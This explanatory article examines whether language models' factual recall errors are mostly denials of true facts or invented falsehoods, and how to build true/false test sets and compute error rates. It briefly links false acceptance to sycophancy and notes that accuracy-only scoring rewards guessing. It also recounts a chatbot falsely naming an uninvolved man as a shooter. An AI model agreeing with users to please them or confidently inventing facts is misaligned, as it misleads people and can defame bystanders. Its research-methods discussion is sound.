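# Whether factual recall errors in language models are denials of true facts or invented falsehoods

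## The two ways to get a fact wrong

A factual recall error is a mistake about the world that a language model makes when it answers from what it learned in training, with no document or search engine to consult. The model may reject something true or assert something false. Researchers have been trying to find out which error is more common and what that shows about how models store facts.

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that hold what it learns. Developers then train it further to answer questions, and it writes each answer one word at a time.

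Researchers can't read a list of facts from a language model's weights, so they ask the model questions and score its replies against facts already established as true. Many take these from a knowledge base (or knowledge graph), a structured store of facts such as Wikidata or DBpedia. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 10 million DBpedia facts and gives (Barack Obama, birthPlace, Hawaii) as an example.

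### One fact, two questions

A tester can turn that triple into a question in two ways. The first is to state the fact and ask whether it is true: "Is it true that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii?" The second is to leave out the object and ask the model to supply it: "Where was Barack Obama born?" Researchers call the first task verification and the second generation.

Verification needs false statements as well as true ones, because otherwise a model could get full marks by always answering "true". Liu and colleagues make the false statements by replacing one part of a triple with something else from the knowledge base, such as Hawaii with Chicago. Verification has four possible outcomes, compared with three for the open question, because there are two kinds of statement and two possible verdicts on each.

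| Question | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Obama was born in Hawaii? | Yes | Correct yes |
| Is it true that Obama was born in Hawaii? | No | Denial |
| Is it true that Obama was born in Chicago? | Yes | False acceptance |
| Is it true that Obama was born in Chicago? | No | Correct no |
| Where was Obama born? | Hawaii | Right answer |
| Where was Obama born? | Some other place | Invention |
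| Where was Obama born? | "I don't know", or a refusal | Abstention |

In statistical terms, a denial is a false negative and a false acceptance is a false positive. An invention is any falsehood that comes from the model rather than the tester. If a model is asked the open question "Where was Obama born?" and answers "Chicago", it has invented a birthplace for him, even though Chicago is a real city.

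*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case of invention. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some yes-or-no tests also allow abstention. Liu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a third reply alongside true and false. When a test insists on yes or no, a model that lacks the fact cannot abstain, so some of the recorded denials and false acceptances will be guesses.

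### False acceptance is not invention

False acceptance and invention are different errors, although both end with the model affirming something untrue. In a false acceptance, the model fails to object to a falsehood the tester chose, whereas in an invention it has to come up with the falsehood itself.

The number of false statements a model accepts therefore depends on which ones the tester chooses, which has no equivalent when the model invents an answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" far more easily than "The capital of France is London". Lucky guesses are also more common on yes-or-no questions. Flipping a coin gets half of them right on average, whereas a guess at someone's birthday has one chance in 365, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes.

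The two errors can even come apart on a single fact. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on made-up facts, for instance that a fictional drug cures a fictional disease, and then trained them further on text in which the answer had changed. Asked the open question, the models switched to the new answer and all but stopped giving the old one. Asked to verify the old answer, they went on confirming it, while confirming the new one too. On the open question such a model makes no error, and on the yes-or-no question it accepts a statement that the later training text had replaced. (In fairness to the models, no sentence in that text told them that the old answer had become false.)

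Abstention does not carry over from one form to the other either. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model that Davidson and colleagues tested, refused most open questions on thinly documented topics but was not as cautious with yes-or-no questions, so declining to invent answers did not protect it from giving wrong verdicts.

There is a mathematical link between judging and producing, though it is looser than it first appears. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a result that concerns models fresh from next-word training. They turn such a model into a judge by a mechanical rule: call a text valid if the probability that the model gives it is above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible erroneous texts), and call it an error otherwise. They score this judge on a mixture, half of it valid texts and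 half randomly drawn errors. The model's rate of producing errors must then be at least about twice the judge's rate of misclassification:

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid texts ÷ erroneous texts) − δ

The subtracted ratio is small for a subject like birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies in the text, and it tends to be small after this stage of training. So if a judge built from the model cannot separate right dates from wrong ones, the model will often write wrong ones.

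But the judge in this proof is built from probabilities, not from the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The proof counts two kinds of misclassification together: valid texts marked as errors, which correspond to denials, and errors marked as valid, which correspond to false acceptances. The theorem cannot be used to infer a false-acceptance rate from an invention rate, or the reverse.

### What researchers call a hallucination

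The usual vocabulary does not clearly separate these errors. Davidson and colleagues apply "hallucination" to wrong answers to open questions, and they connect false acceptance with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, use "hallucination" for denials. They gave models a passage and a statement that was true according to the passage, and when a model judged the statement false, they classified the mistake as "input-conflicting hallucination". Their test measures reading rather than recall, since the passage contains the evidence. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, define a hallucination as "false information that a language model outputs", which covers denial, false acceptance and invention.

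*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does subdivide errors, separating output that contradicts established knowledge from output that nobody can check against it, such as a person or a book that does not exist. Under this scheme, a denial that Obama was born in Hawaii and the answer "Chicago" are both contradictions, and only a non-existent birthplace would be a fabrication. That distinction is sensible for somebody who wants to correct a text, but it does not separate denying a true fact from inventing a false one. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, lists hallucination among several terms that researchers often use inconsistently. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted as a hallucination.

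### What a single accuracy figure hides

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, doesn't distinguish between denying true statements and accepting false ones. Suppose a test has 100 true statements and 100 false ones. A model that denies 40 of the true statements and a model that accepts 40 of the false ones both score 80% if they make no other mistakes.

The same thing happens with open questions. OpenAI has figures for this from a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current systems, but the comparison still illustrates the point.

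| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy o4-mini is slightly the better model. It also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, because it almost never abstains.

One model can look quite different depending on the form of the question, too. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4, on a low reasoning setting, about the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time. Shown the right score, it confirmed it in 80% of cases, and shown a wrong score, it rejected it in 88%. That works out at roughly 20% denial and 12% false acceptance, against a failure rate of 50% on the open question, all for one model on one kind of fact. (The margins of error on the two verification figures, six points and five, are wide enough to overlap, so this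 is weak evidence of any lean towards denial. And a 50% failure rate does not reveal how many of the failures were inventions and how many abstentions.)

### Why the difference matters

The basketball figures also show how the errors land on users. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about a score from 2013. Alice is right, and each asks the model to check their own version. In 70% of cases the model backs Alice alone. In 17.6% it rejects both scores, so a denial has left the pair with nothing. In 10% it accepts both, and thanks to a false acceptance each walks away believing that the machine took their side. Bob alone wins in the remaining 2.4%. (These percentages are what one gets by multiplying the two verification rates, so they assume that the model's verdict on one score does not depend on its verdict on the other.)

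Both kinds of error can do more harm outside sport. International Business Times' *False AI 'Fact-checks' Stir Online Chaos After Kirk Assassination* describes what chatbots told people after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A day later, the X account of the chatbot Perplexity stated that Kirk was "still alive", a denial that made people doubt a real event. The account of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, claimed that the authorities had identified the shooter and named an uninvolved 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto. Thousands of posts repeated the accusation. It is unclear whether Grok made up the name or picked it up from rumours online, so this error may not be an invention in the strict sense.

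False acceptance also occurs in everyday use. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several of Google's Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims its reporters were checking. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. In many of them, a model called a fake picture real, and most of the models asked about an AI-generated image of an aircraft cabin window made this mistake. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked in total, so the count shows that the error occurs but not how often. In one reply, a Gemini model correctly said there were no reports that Prince William had challenged the Mayor of London over the city's priorities, but wrongly added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. These cases are clear evidence about harm, but breaking news is a poor test of recall because the events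 happened after the models were trained and chatbots often search the web.

The harm a wrong answer does depends on how it is used. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that a limit set too high is worse than a study aid's small errors. They also cite OpenAI's ranking of replies, which puts a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. That ranking treats denial, false acceptance and invention as equally bad, which may suit a developer's general policy but doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a model as a fact-checker or as a reference book.

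Remedies may differ too. Kalai and colleagues blame invention partly on scoring, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" always makes guessing worthwhile. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This might well reduce inventions, but it is less clear that it would stop a model from denying true facts, especially if the model does so confidently. The behaviour of GPT-5.4 Nano suggests that caution on open questions does not always carry over to verdicts on statements. If false acceptance comes from a habit of agreeing with the user, training should target that habit. Wrong replies of any kind may also have another cause, since Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model often holds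 a fact in its weights that a given question fails to bring out.

Whether models mostly deny truths or make up falsehoods involves three questions: how to count the errors, which way they lean for different models and conditions, and what any lean reveals. Counting is complicated because denials are a share of the true statements in a test, false acceptances a share of the false ones, and inventions a share of the open questions. A lean also needs interpretation, because a model that answered "no" to everything would deny every true statement, and those denials would be no evidence of which facts it had stored.

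## Building a test set of true and false statements

Comparing how often a model denies true statements with how often it accepts false ones requires a test that contains both. Many well-known tests of factual recall contain only true statements, so they cannot measure false acceptances.

### Tests that contain only true facts

The most influential of these tests is LAMA. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni and colleagues wrote each triple as a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of France is ___", and had the model rank every word in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the gap. The model scored better the higher it ranked the true word. BERT-large, the best model they tested, ranked it first 32.3% of the time. Ranking another word first counts as a miss but not as a denial, because nobody asked the model whether Paris was the capital. No result on LAMA can count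 as a false acceptance either.

Later tests fixed other faults in LAMA but still included no false statements. LAMA could only handle answers that were a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads and writes as one unit. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) lets models write out longer answers and allows for questions with several right answers. For example, Wikidata lists five languages for the actress Natalie Portman. A model that answers "English; Spanish; French; Italian" has named three of the five, which is 60% recall, and three of its four answers are right, which is 75% precision. Italian is an invention, so KAMEL can detect inventions as well as omissions, but it can't test whether a model would accept a false statement presented to it.

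*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) compares whole sentences. To test the capital of Uganda, it takes one sentence for each candidate city and computes its log-likelihood, which is closer to zero the more probable the sentence is under the model. In the paper's illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2 and the runner-up, Bandar Seri Begawan, scores −7.1, so the model passes. But the ranking only orders the candidates, so a model that ranks Kampala first might still answer yes when asked whether Bandar Seri Begawan is the capital, just as the models that Davidson and colleagues trained confirmed two rival answers at once.

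The newest test in this line is DEER-probe, from *Cosine Similarity as Logits?* by Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026). Its main advance is speed. BEAR has to run the model on every pairing of a question with a candidate answer, whereas DEER-probe turns each question and each candidate into a list of numbers once and measures how similar the lists are. On a graph with about 93,000 questions and 41,000 candidates, Jinno and colleagues estimate that BEAR would need 330 days to test GPT-2 Small, a very old and very small model. DEER-probe took 16 minutes. Its ranks also showed no relation to the length of an answer's name, while BEAR tended to rank longer names lower. DEER-probe still measures where the true object ranks among the candidates.

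A true-or-false test can't show whether a model accepts falsehoods if all the statements are true. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) turns triples from a knowledge graph into statements, asks the model to answer "True" or "False", and counts a fact as known if the model answers "True". If all the triples are true, the only errors this procedure can record are denials.

So the tester needs false statements, and has to make them, because a knowledge base hardly ever contains any.

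### Choosing the facts

Some relations are inherently poor test material. Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and removed two-thirds by hand. They dropped a person's place of residence because people move. They dropped the material an object is made from because Wikidata often lists only the main components, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. They also dropped "country", which Wikidata uses for ships, websites, events and much else, because no single sentence pattern means the same thing for all of them.

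The choice of subjects also matters, because a random draw from Wikidata yields mostly obscure entries. In LAMA, Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on, because the dataset includes many small islands that hardly anyone has written about. For the main version of BEAR, Wiland and colleagues excluded anything whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. Both choices are defensible, but a denial rate for uninhabited islets doesn't measure the same thing as a denial rate for famous people.

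### Turning triples into sentences

The usual method is to fill in a template, a fixed sentence with slots for the subject and the object. But a model may err because of the wording rather than the fact. When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", the accuracy of one BERT model fell by about 80%. Too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the drop. Llama 2 models showed no such drop, so the problem may be smaller for later models. BEAR still uses three templates for each relation and reports the average.

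A language model can write the sentences instead. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, gave Wikidata triples to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which turned each into a sentence in eight languages. These sentences read better than templated ones and the method works at any scale, but a sentence may not mean exactly what its triple meant. Gemini was also one of the five models they tested, so they warn that it may have had an advantage on sentences it wrote and use it only as a baseline.

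Their results also show that testing the same model in different languages can give quite different pictures of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, denied 20% of the true statements in English and accepted about 30% of the false ones, which they made by swapping in a random subject. In Korean it denied 12% of the true statements and accepted 75% of the false ones.

Each statement has to make sense on its own, whoever writes it. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test that uses statements from books, forbids phrases like "our country" and "this region", which are unclear without the surrounding text.

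### Making the false statements

Researchers call swaps like Chicago for Hawaii negative sampling. Everything depends on what the tester swaps in.

The easiest way to make a false statement is to replace part of a true one at random. An early test built this way from ConceptNet, a knowledge base of everyday facts, includes the statements that a closet is used for playing baseball and that tickling involves a supermarket. In *NEGATER*, Safavi, Zhu and Koutra (2021) trained a BERT model to separate the test's true statements from its false ones, and it scored slightly above the 95% that the test's creators estimated for humans. They took this as a sign that the test was too easy, not that BERT had better common sense than people.

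Replacing an entity with another of the same type, such as one city or army with another, produces a statement that a person might believe. A near miss uses a replacement that also closely resembles the original. To find near misses, Safavi and colleagues took the phrases closest in meaning to the one they were replacing, then ranked the resulting statements by how strongly each conflicted with what a trained model had learned. One such statement was that a zookeeper is found in a jungle. They could not guarantee that all of the statements were false.

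Easy falsehoods lower the measured false-positive rate because that rate is an average over all the false statements in the test set. For example, a model might deny 10% of true statements, accept 20% of near misses and accept no absurd statements. If all the false statements are absurd, its false-positive rate is 0% and it seems to lean strongly towards denial. If half are absurd and half are near misses, the rate is 10% and the model shows no lean. If all are near misses, the rate is 20% and the model seems to lean towards accepting falsehoods. The denial rate is 10% in all three cases because the true statements are the same.

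It is less clear than this suggests how much harder plausible falsehoods are to judge. *CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) tested five programs that complete knowledge graphs, none of them language models. Their accuracy was close to 100% when the false triples had random objects, and 13 to 19 points lower with "hard" false triples, such as that Chopin was a conductor or that Vatican City belongs to UNESCO. But Safavi and Koutra chose the hard triples from wrong answers that the same five programs had ranked in their top ten, which explains some of the drop.

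Park and colleagues found the opposite in language models. They tested five models in eight languages on false statements made by swapping in either a random object or a more closely related one found through Wikidata's links. In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models rejected the related swaps at least as often as the random ones. In English, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 33% of statements with a random object and 24% of those with a related one. Mistral Nemo, another small model, accepted both kinds at similar rates.

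Park and colleagues suggest that nonsense is so unlike anything in the training text that the models respond to it erratically. That seems plausible, but Gemini may also have sometimes made senseless triples more reasonable when turning them into sentences. Mislabelling probably doesn't explain the result, because a related entity is more likely than a random one to make the sentence true by accident, which would have made the models look worse on the plausible set. Apart from Gemini, all five are small models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so we don't know whether the largest current systems behave the same way. A tester can't assume that a swap is hard because it looks hard, so it is safer to report a separate rate for each kind of falsehood.

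Swaps also produce only one kind of error. To get others, *Encyclo-K* uses a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to rewrite correct statements as deceptive ones, for example by reversing cause and effect, changing when something happens, or extending a claim beyond its proper scope. The "false" labels are then correct only if the model succeeded in making the statements false.

### When the label is wrong

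A knowledge base holds only the facts that people or programs have entered, so it is always incomplete. A tester who treats everything missing from it as false is making the closed-world assumption. The more cautious open-world assumption treats a missing statement as unknown. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with James Joyce. Under the closed-world assumption, a program that names a book he wrote is marked wrong if the book is missing from the test data.

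Kalo and Fichtel give the simpler example of Barack Obama, who speaks English and Indonesian, both of which Wikidata lists. LAMA's scoring allows only one right answer per question, so when that answer is English, "Indonesian" is marked wrong. The danger is greater in a true-or-false test. If Wikidata listed only English, a tester could swap in Indonesian, label the resulting true statement false, and record a false acceptance for any model that correctly accepted it. Park and colleagues check every swapped triple against Wikidata and draw again if they find it there, but this misses true statements that Wikidata lacks.

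A small example shows what this does to the figures. Suppose a test has 1,000 supposedly false statements, of which 5% are in fact true. The model accepts those 50 and rejects the other 950. It has made no mistakes, yet its apparent false-positive rate is 5%. More generally, if *e* is the share of "false" statements that are really true, and the model treats them like any other true statement, then:

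apparent false-positive rate = (1 − *e*) × real false-positive rate + *e* × (1 − real denial rate)

If *e* is 5%, the real false-positive rate is 2% and the real denial rate is 10%, the apparent false-positive rate is 6.4%. About seven in ten of the recorded false acceptances would be correct answers. Bad labels account for little of the apparent rate when a model is weak, because it makes many errors of its own, but they can account for most of it when the model is strong.

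Knowledge bases also contain wrong or outdated entries, so a recorded denial may be correct. *ASGM-KG* (2024) describes a test of an automatic checker on the smallest CoDEx set. The checker rejected 448 of the 1,838 triples labelled true, an apparent denial rate of 24%. The researchers then looked up all 448 and decided that 269 were false. Without those, 179 denials remain among 1,569 true triples, or 11%. This correction is probably too generous to the checker, because the people who looked up the triples had built it, and a wrong entry that it had accepted would not have been among the 448. But even if they were right about only half of the 269, the 24% rate would still be much too high.

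Both kinds of bad label can turn up in a single pair. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes instructions for making false statements by swapping names, and one of the worked examples turns "The 1896 Summer Olympics occurred in Paris" into the same sentence with Athens. The 1896 Games took place in Athens. A model with perfect recall would reject the "true" sentence and accept the "false" one, and score two errors out of two. (This is only an example in a prompt, so it is no guide to how often such things happen.)

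The two kinds of bad label inflate different error rates, so they can also make a model seem biased toward one kind of mistake. A good model will seem to deny facts if only the false statements in the test set were carefully checked, and to accept falsehoods if only the true ones were.

The obvious remedy is to check the triples by hand. The test sets in *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) each hold 500 true triples and 500 same-type falsehoods, and people removed any falsehoods that turned out to be supportable. Safavi and Koutra also labelled their hard triples by hand. When two other people judged 100 of these, their verdicts matched the originals 89.5% of the time on average, so even careful labelling leaves some doubt. In most of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had called the triple true and the other judges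 called it false. This is safer for a set of falsehoods than the reverse, because the doubtful triples are left out of it.

Another option is to add a third label for statements that the evidence doesn't settle. The judge in *Beyond Questions* (2026), which scores facts that a model has volunteered, compares each triple with passages from Wikipedia and the web and labels it supported, contradicted or undetermined. Conflicting evidence counts as undetermined. A statement therefore counts as false only if the passages contradict it, though the accuracy of the labels depends on the quality of the passages found.

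Safavi and colleagues found a source of false statements in ConceptNet, which has a few negated relations such as "is not a". Removing the "not" makes the statement false, without any guesswork about missing facts. Only 3% of the triples in the test they started from had such relations.

### One true answer for each subject

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) needed more than a million labelled statements to train small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. That was far too many to check by hand. Their method would work equally well for a question-and-answer test.

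They kept 37 Wikidata relations that they describe as near one-to-one, because swapping in a different object is certain to make a statement false only if the subject has a single correct object. Many subjects can still share an object, as when thousands of people have the same birthplace. Each subject gets one true object and one false object, which is the true object of some other subject in the same relation. Both go into the same hand-written template. For example, the true statement about Bruce Darnell is that he served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps, as somebody else in the data did.

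This makes absurd statements rare, because the false objects are of the right type. "United States Marine Corps" is the correct answer for somebody, so a model can't reject the statement merely because the phrase never appears in true ones. The rest of the sentence is identical, so any difference between a model's two judgments must come from the object.

Some of the 37 relations allow more than one correct answer. They include citizenship, although some people have two, and languages spoken, the relation in Kalo and Fichtel's Obama example. Some of the statements labeled false are therefore probably true. The construction also doesn't correct for true statements that have become outdated. One of the test pairs that Wu and Wei print gives as its true statement that Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson (the singer Katy Perry) is married to Russell Edward Brand, but the couple divorced in 2012. A model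 that answered "no" would be right, but the test would count its answer as a denial of a true fact.

### Names and giveaways

A model might also answer "no" to the sentence about Katy Perry and Russell Brand because it doesn't recognise either of them by the full names used there, even if it knows a good deal about both.

Knowledge bases avoid confusion over names by giving every entity a code. The United States is Q30 in Wikidata, but a sentence has to use a name. Kalo and Fichtel accept any of Wikidata's alternative names as an answer, since models often write "USA" where the main entry has "United States of America". Entities that share a name need extra words to tell them apart. Jinno and colleagues attach a short description to each candidate, so that "deer" comes with a note about antlers that distinguishes it from cattle and their relatives. A true-or-false statement could carry a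 description in the same way, although a longer description gives the model more hints. Wu and Wei leave out the more than 1.9 million entities they found with no reliable name.

A sentence can also reveal its own answer. For example, a model can guess that Apple makes the Apple Watch from the product's name alone. Wiland and colleagues remove subjects whose names reveal the object, and Kalo and Fichtel drop triples like the one linking the Kenya national rugby league team to rugby league. If such triples stay in the test set, models accept true statements without knowing the facts, and the measured denial rate is too low.

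Skewed answers have a similar effect on gap-filling tests. A program with no knowledge of individual facts would score 17.3% on LAMA, more than half of BERT-large's score, by always giving the most common answer in a set of training triples. BEAR avoids this by using each answer equally often within a relation.

The most direct way to look for giveaways is to train a simple classifier on the statements and see whether it can tell true from false by the text alone. Wu and Wei score the classifier by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It did better than guessing on two of their relations, reaching 0.61 on statements that one thing is a subclass of another and 0.85 on given names, where the spelling is a strong hint. For example, somebody called Genichi Kawakami is more likely to have the given name Gen'ichi than Angelo. Wu and Wei left both relations in the test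 and published the scores, so anyone reusing the data can remove those relations.

### A checklist for a true-or-false test set

These checks apply both to building a set and to judging an error rate that someone else has published.

- The set contains false statements as well as true ones, and the testers give a separate error rate for each.
- The testers explain how they made the falsehoods. If they used more than one method, there is a rate for each.
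- Somebody has checked a random sample of both labels by hand. If 5% of the "false" statements turn out to be true, a false-positive rate of 6% means very little.
- Each subject has only one right object, or the testers have ruled out the others by some means better than their absence from the knowledge base.
- The facts don't change, or else the statement includes a date.
- The true and false versions of a statement share a template, and the results hold up under at least one other wording.
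- The names are ones that people actually use, and they pick out a single person or thing.
- A classifier that sees only the text does little better than guessing.
- The testers say how well known the subjects are and which language they used.
- Nobody presents the result as the error rate of real text. Half of the statements in these sets are often false by design, and the falsehoods are the tester's own.

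## Asking the questions and computing the two error rates

Once the test set is ready, the tester asks the model about every statement and sorts the replies into correct yeses, denials, false acceptances and correct noes. The two error rates are then:

false-negative rate = denials ÷ all true statements

false-positive rate = false acceptances ÷ all false statements

Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, published their raw counts, which few studies do. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, a biomedical abstract and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed from the abstract. This tests reading rather than recall, but the arithmetic is the same. They took 1,719 true statements from an existing dataset and made 1,719 false ones by swapping the object. Adding up their results gives:

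| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| True statements (1,719) | 764 | 955 |
| False statements (1,719) | 107 | 1,612 |

The model denied 955 of 1,719 true statements, or 56%, and accepted 107 of 1,719 false ones, or 6%.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most papers report other figures. Precision is the share of the model's yeses that are right, here 764 of 871, or 88%. Recall is the share of true statements that the model accepts, here 44%, so it is simply 100% minus the false-negative rate. (This "recall" is a statistical term and has nothing to do with remembering.) F1 combines precision and recall in a single score, which is low if either of them is low:

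F1 for true statements = 2 × correct yeses ÷ (2 × correct yeses + denials + false acceptances)

That comes to 0.59 here. The formula leaves out correct noes, so a tester who cares about false statements computes a second F1 with correct noes in place of correct yeses. That score is 0.75. The denominator of each score includes the sum of denials and false acceptances, so neither score alone shows which error was more common.

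### What the base rate changes

Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of statements in the set that are true. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, use three datasets with very different base rates: 54% for FactBench, 85% for DBpedia and 99% for YAGO. Suppose a model denies 20% of true statements and accepts 20% of false ones, whichever dataset it is judging. Its scores would be:

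| Base rate | Denials as a share of all errors | Precision for true statements | F1 for true statements | F1 for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The model behaves identically in every row. On the last dataset it seems hopeless at spotting falsehoods and nearly all its errors are denials, but only because there are hardly any falsehoods to spot or accept. In general:

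share of errors that are denials = *b* × FNR ÷ (*b* × FNR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

where *b* is the base rate and FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The two rates themselves don't move with *b*, because each uses only one kind of statement. As Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, notes of a similar test, an uneven split affects only how precisely a tester can estimate them, and the smaller class sets the limit.

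Whether models mostly deny truths can therefore have two correct answers, depending on the purpose of the question. Someone using a model to clean up a knowledge base that is 85% true will want to know what share of the model's errors are denials, because that determines the mix of mistakes they will have to sort through. Understanding how the model itself behaves requires the two error rates.

### Discrimination and response bias

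The two rates still depend on both how well a model tells true statements from false ones and how readily it says "yes". A model can lower its false-positive rate by learning more facts or just by saying "no" more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, measures the ability and the tendency separately.

The theory assumes that each statement produces some amount of evidence that it is true. True statements produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, and response bias, *c*, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them. Testers estimate both from the hit rate, which is the share of true statements accepted, and the false-positive rate:

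d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model's answers don't distinguish true from false. A positive *c* means the model answers "yes" only when the evidence is strong and so leans towards denial, a negative *c* means it leans towards acceptance, and a *c* of zero means the two error rates are equal.

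A model with both error rates at 20% has a d′ of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. Another model might deny 40% of true statements and accept 7.6% of false ones. Its d′ is also 1.68, but its *c* is 0.59. By d′, the two models are equally good at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and the second is just less likely to answer "yes".

These formulas fail when a model makes no errors of one kind, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people guessing whether a teammate was an AI, gives the usual correction, which is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before dividing. The corrected result depends on the size of the test. Having no false acceptances adds 3.4 to a model's d′ if the test had 1,288 false statements, but only 1.8 if it had 14.

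A d′ near these limits needs careful interpretation even with the repair. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to say whether they had come up with a word pair or read it in the prompt. All of them recognised nearly all of their own pairs, so the differences in d′ came entirely from how often they wrongly claimed to have come up with pairs they had read.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for both groups, which may not hold for language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. In all 42 conditions, the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. Judging statements is a different task, but if the same holds there, d′ will change somewhat with the cut-off even when the model's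 knowledge stays the same.

### Choices that move the rates

Before computing the error rates, the tester has to decide what counts as a "no". Suppose a model gets 100 true statements and answers "yes" to 60, "no" to 20 and "I don't know" to 20. Its false-negative rate is 20% if only "no" counts as a denial, 25% if the tester drops the "I don't know" replies, and 40% if every answer except "yes" counts. Offering "I don't know" as an option may also change how often the model says "no". The safest course is to report the abstentions separately, as the study of AI teammates did with its "Not sure" replies.

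Adam and Kliegr used the strictest scoring. Their model could choose between direct proof in the text, "some indications" and no support, and they counted "some indications" as a "no". They explain that this favours precision over recall, and that counting those answers as a "yes" would have produced fewer denials and more false acceptances. Their 56% is therefore partly a result of this scoring choice, but we can't tell from their totals how much.

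Some replies fit none of the options. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 models whether conclusions followed from premises. When the 8-billion-parameter model could write freely, it scored 84.8%, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Among the rest, it was right almost 94% of the time. Its accuracy was also about 94% under forced choice, which compares only the probabilities of the two answer words. Counting those 113 replies as "NO" would have recorded denials that the model never made.

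Forced choice requires a cut-off too. By default the answer is whichever word is more probable, but that may be a poor cut-off. The smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. Its false-negative rate was 0%, its false-positive rate was 100% and its accuracy was 50%. Yet it usually gave "YES" a larger probability margin over "NO" for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off using other logical structures, and accuracy rose to 81%. The test involved logic rather than recalled facts, and the model is tiny, but the same thing could happen with any yes-or-no question. Testers with access to the probabilities therefore often report AUROC as well, since it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

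The order of the options can matter just as much. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and one model's share of "AI" answers on short chat messages fell from 89% to 0% when he swapped the order of the two words. He therefore averaged over both orders. He also left a model out of the statistical comparisons whenever the two answer words together received less than 30% of its probability.

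The tester also has to choose a sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters into each word. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% always outputs "yes" at temperature zero, but outputs "no" four times in ten at temperature one. If that were its probability for every true statement, its false-negative rate would be 0% at temperature zero and 40% at temperature one. Asking each question many times at temperature one and taking the majority answer would bring the rate back to about 0%, whereas counting every reply would leave it at 40%. A tester therefore needs to state the temperature and how they combined repeated replies.

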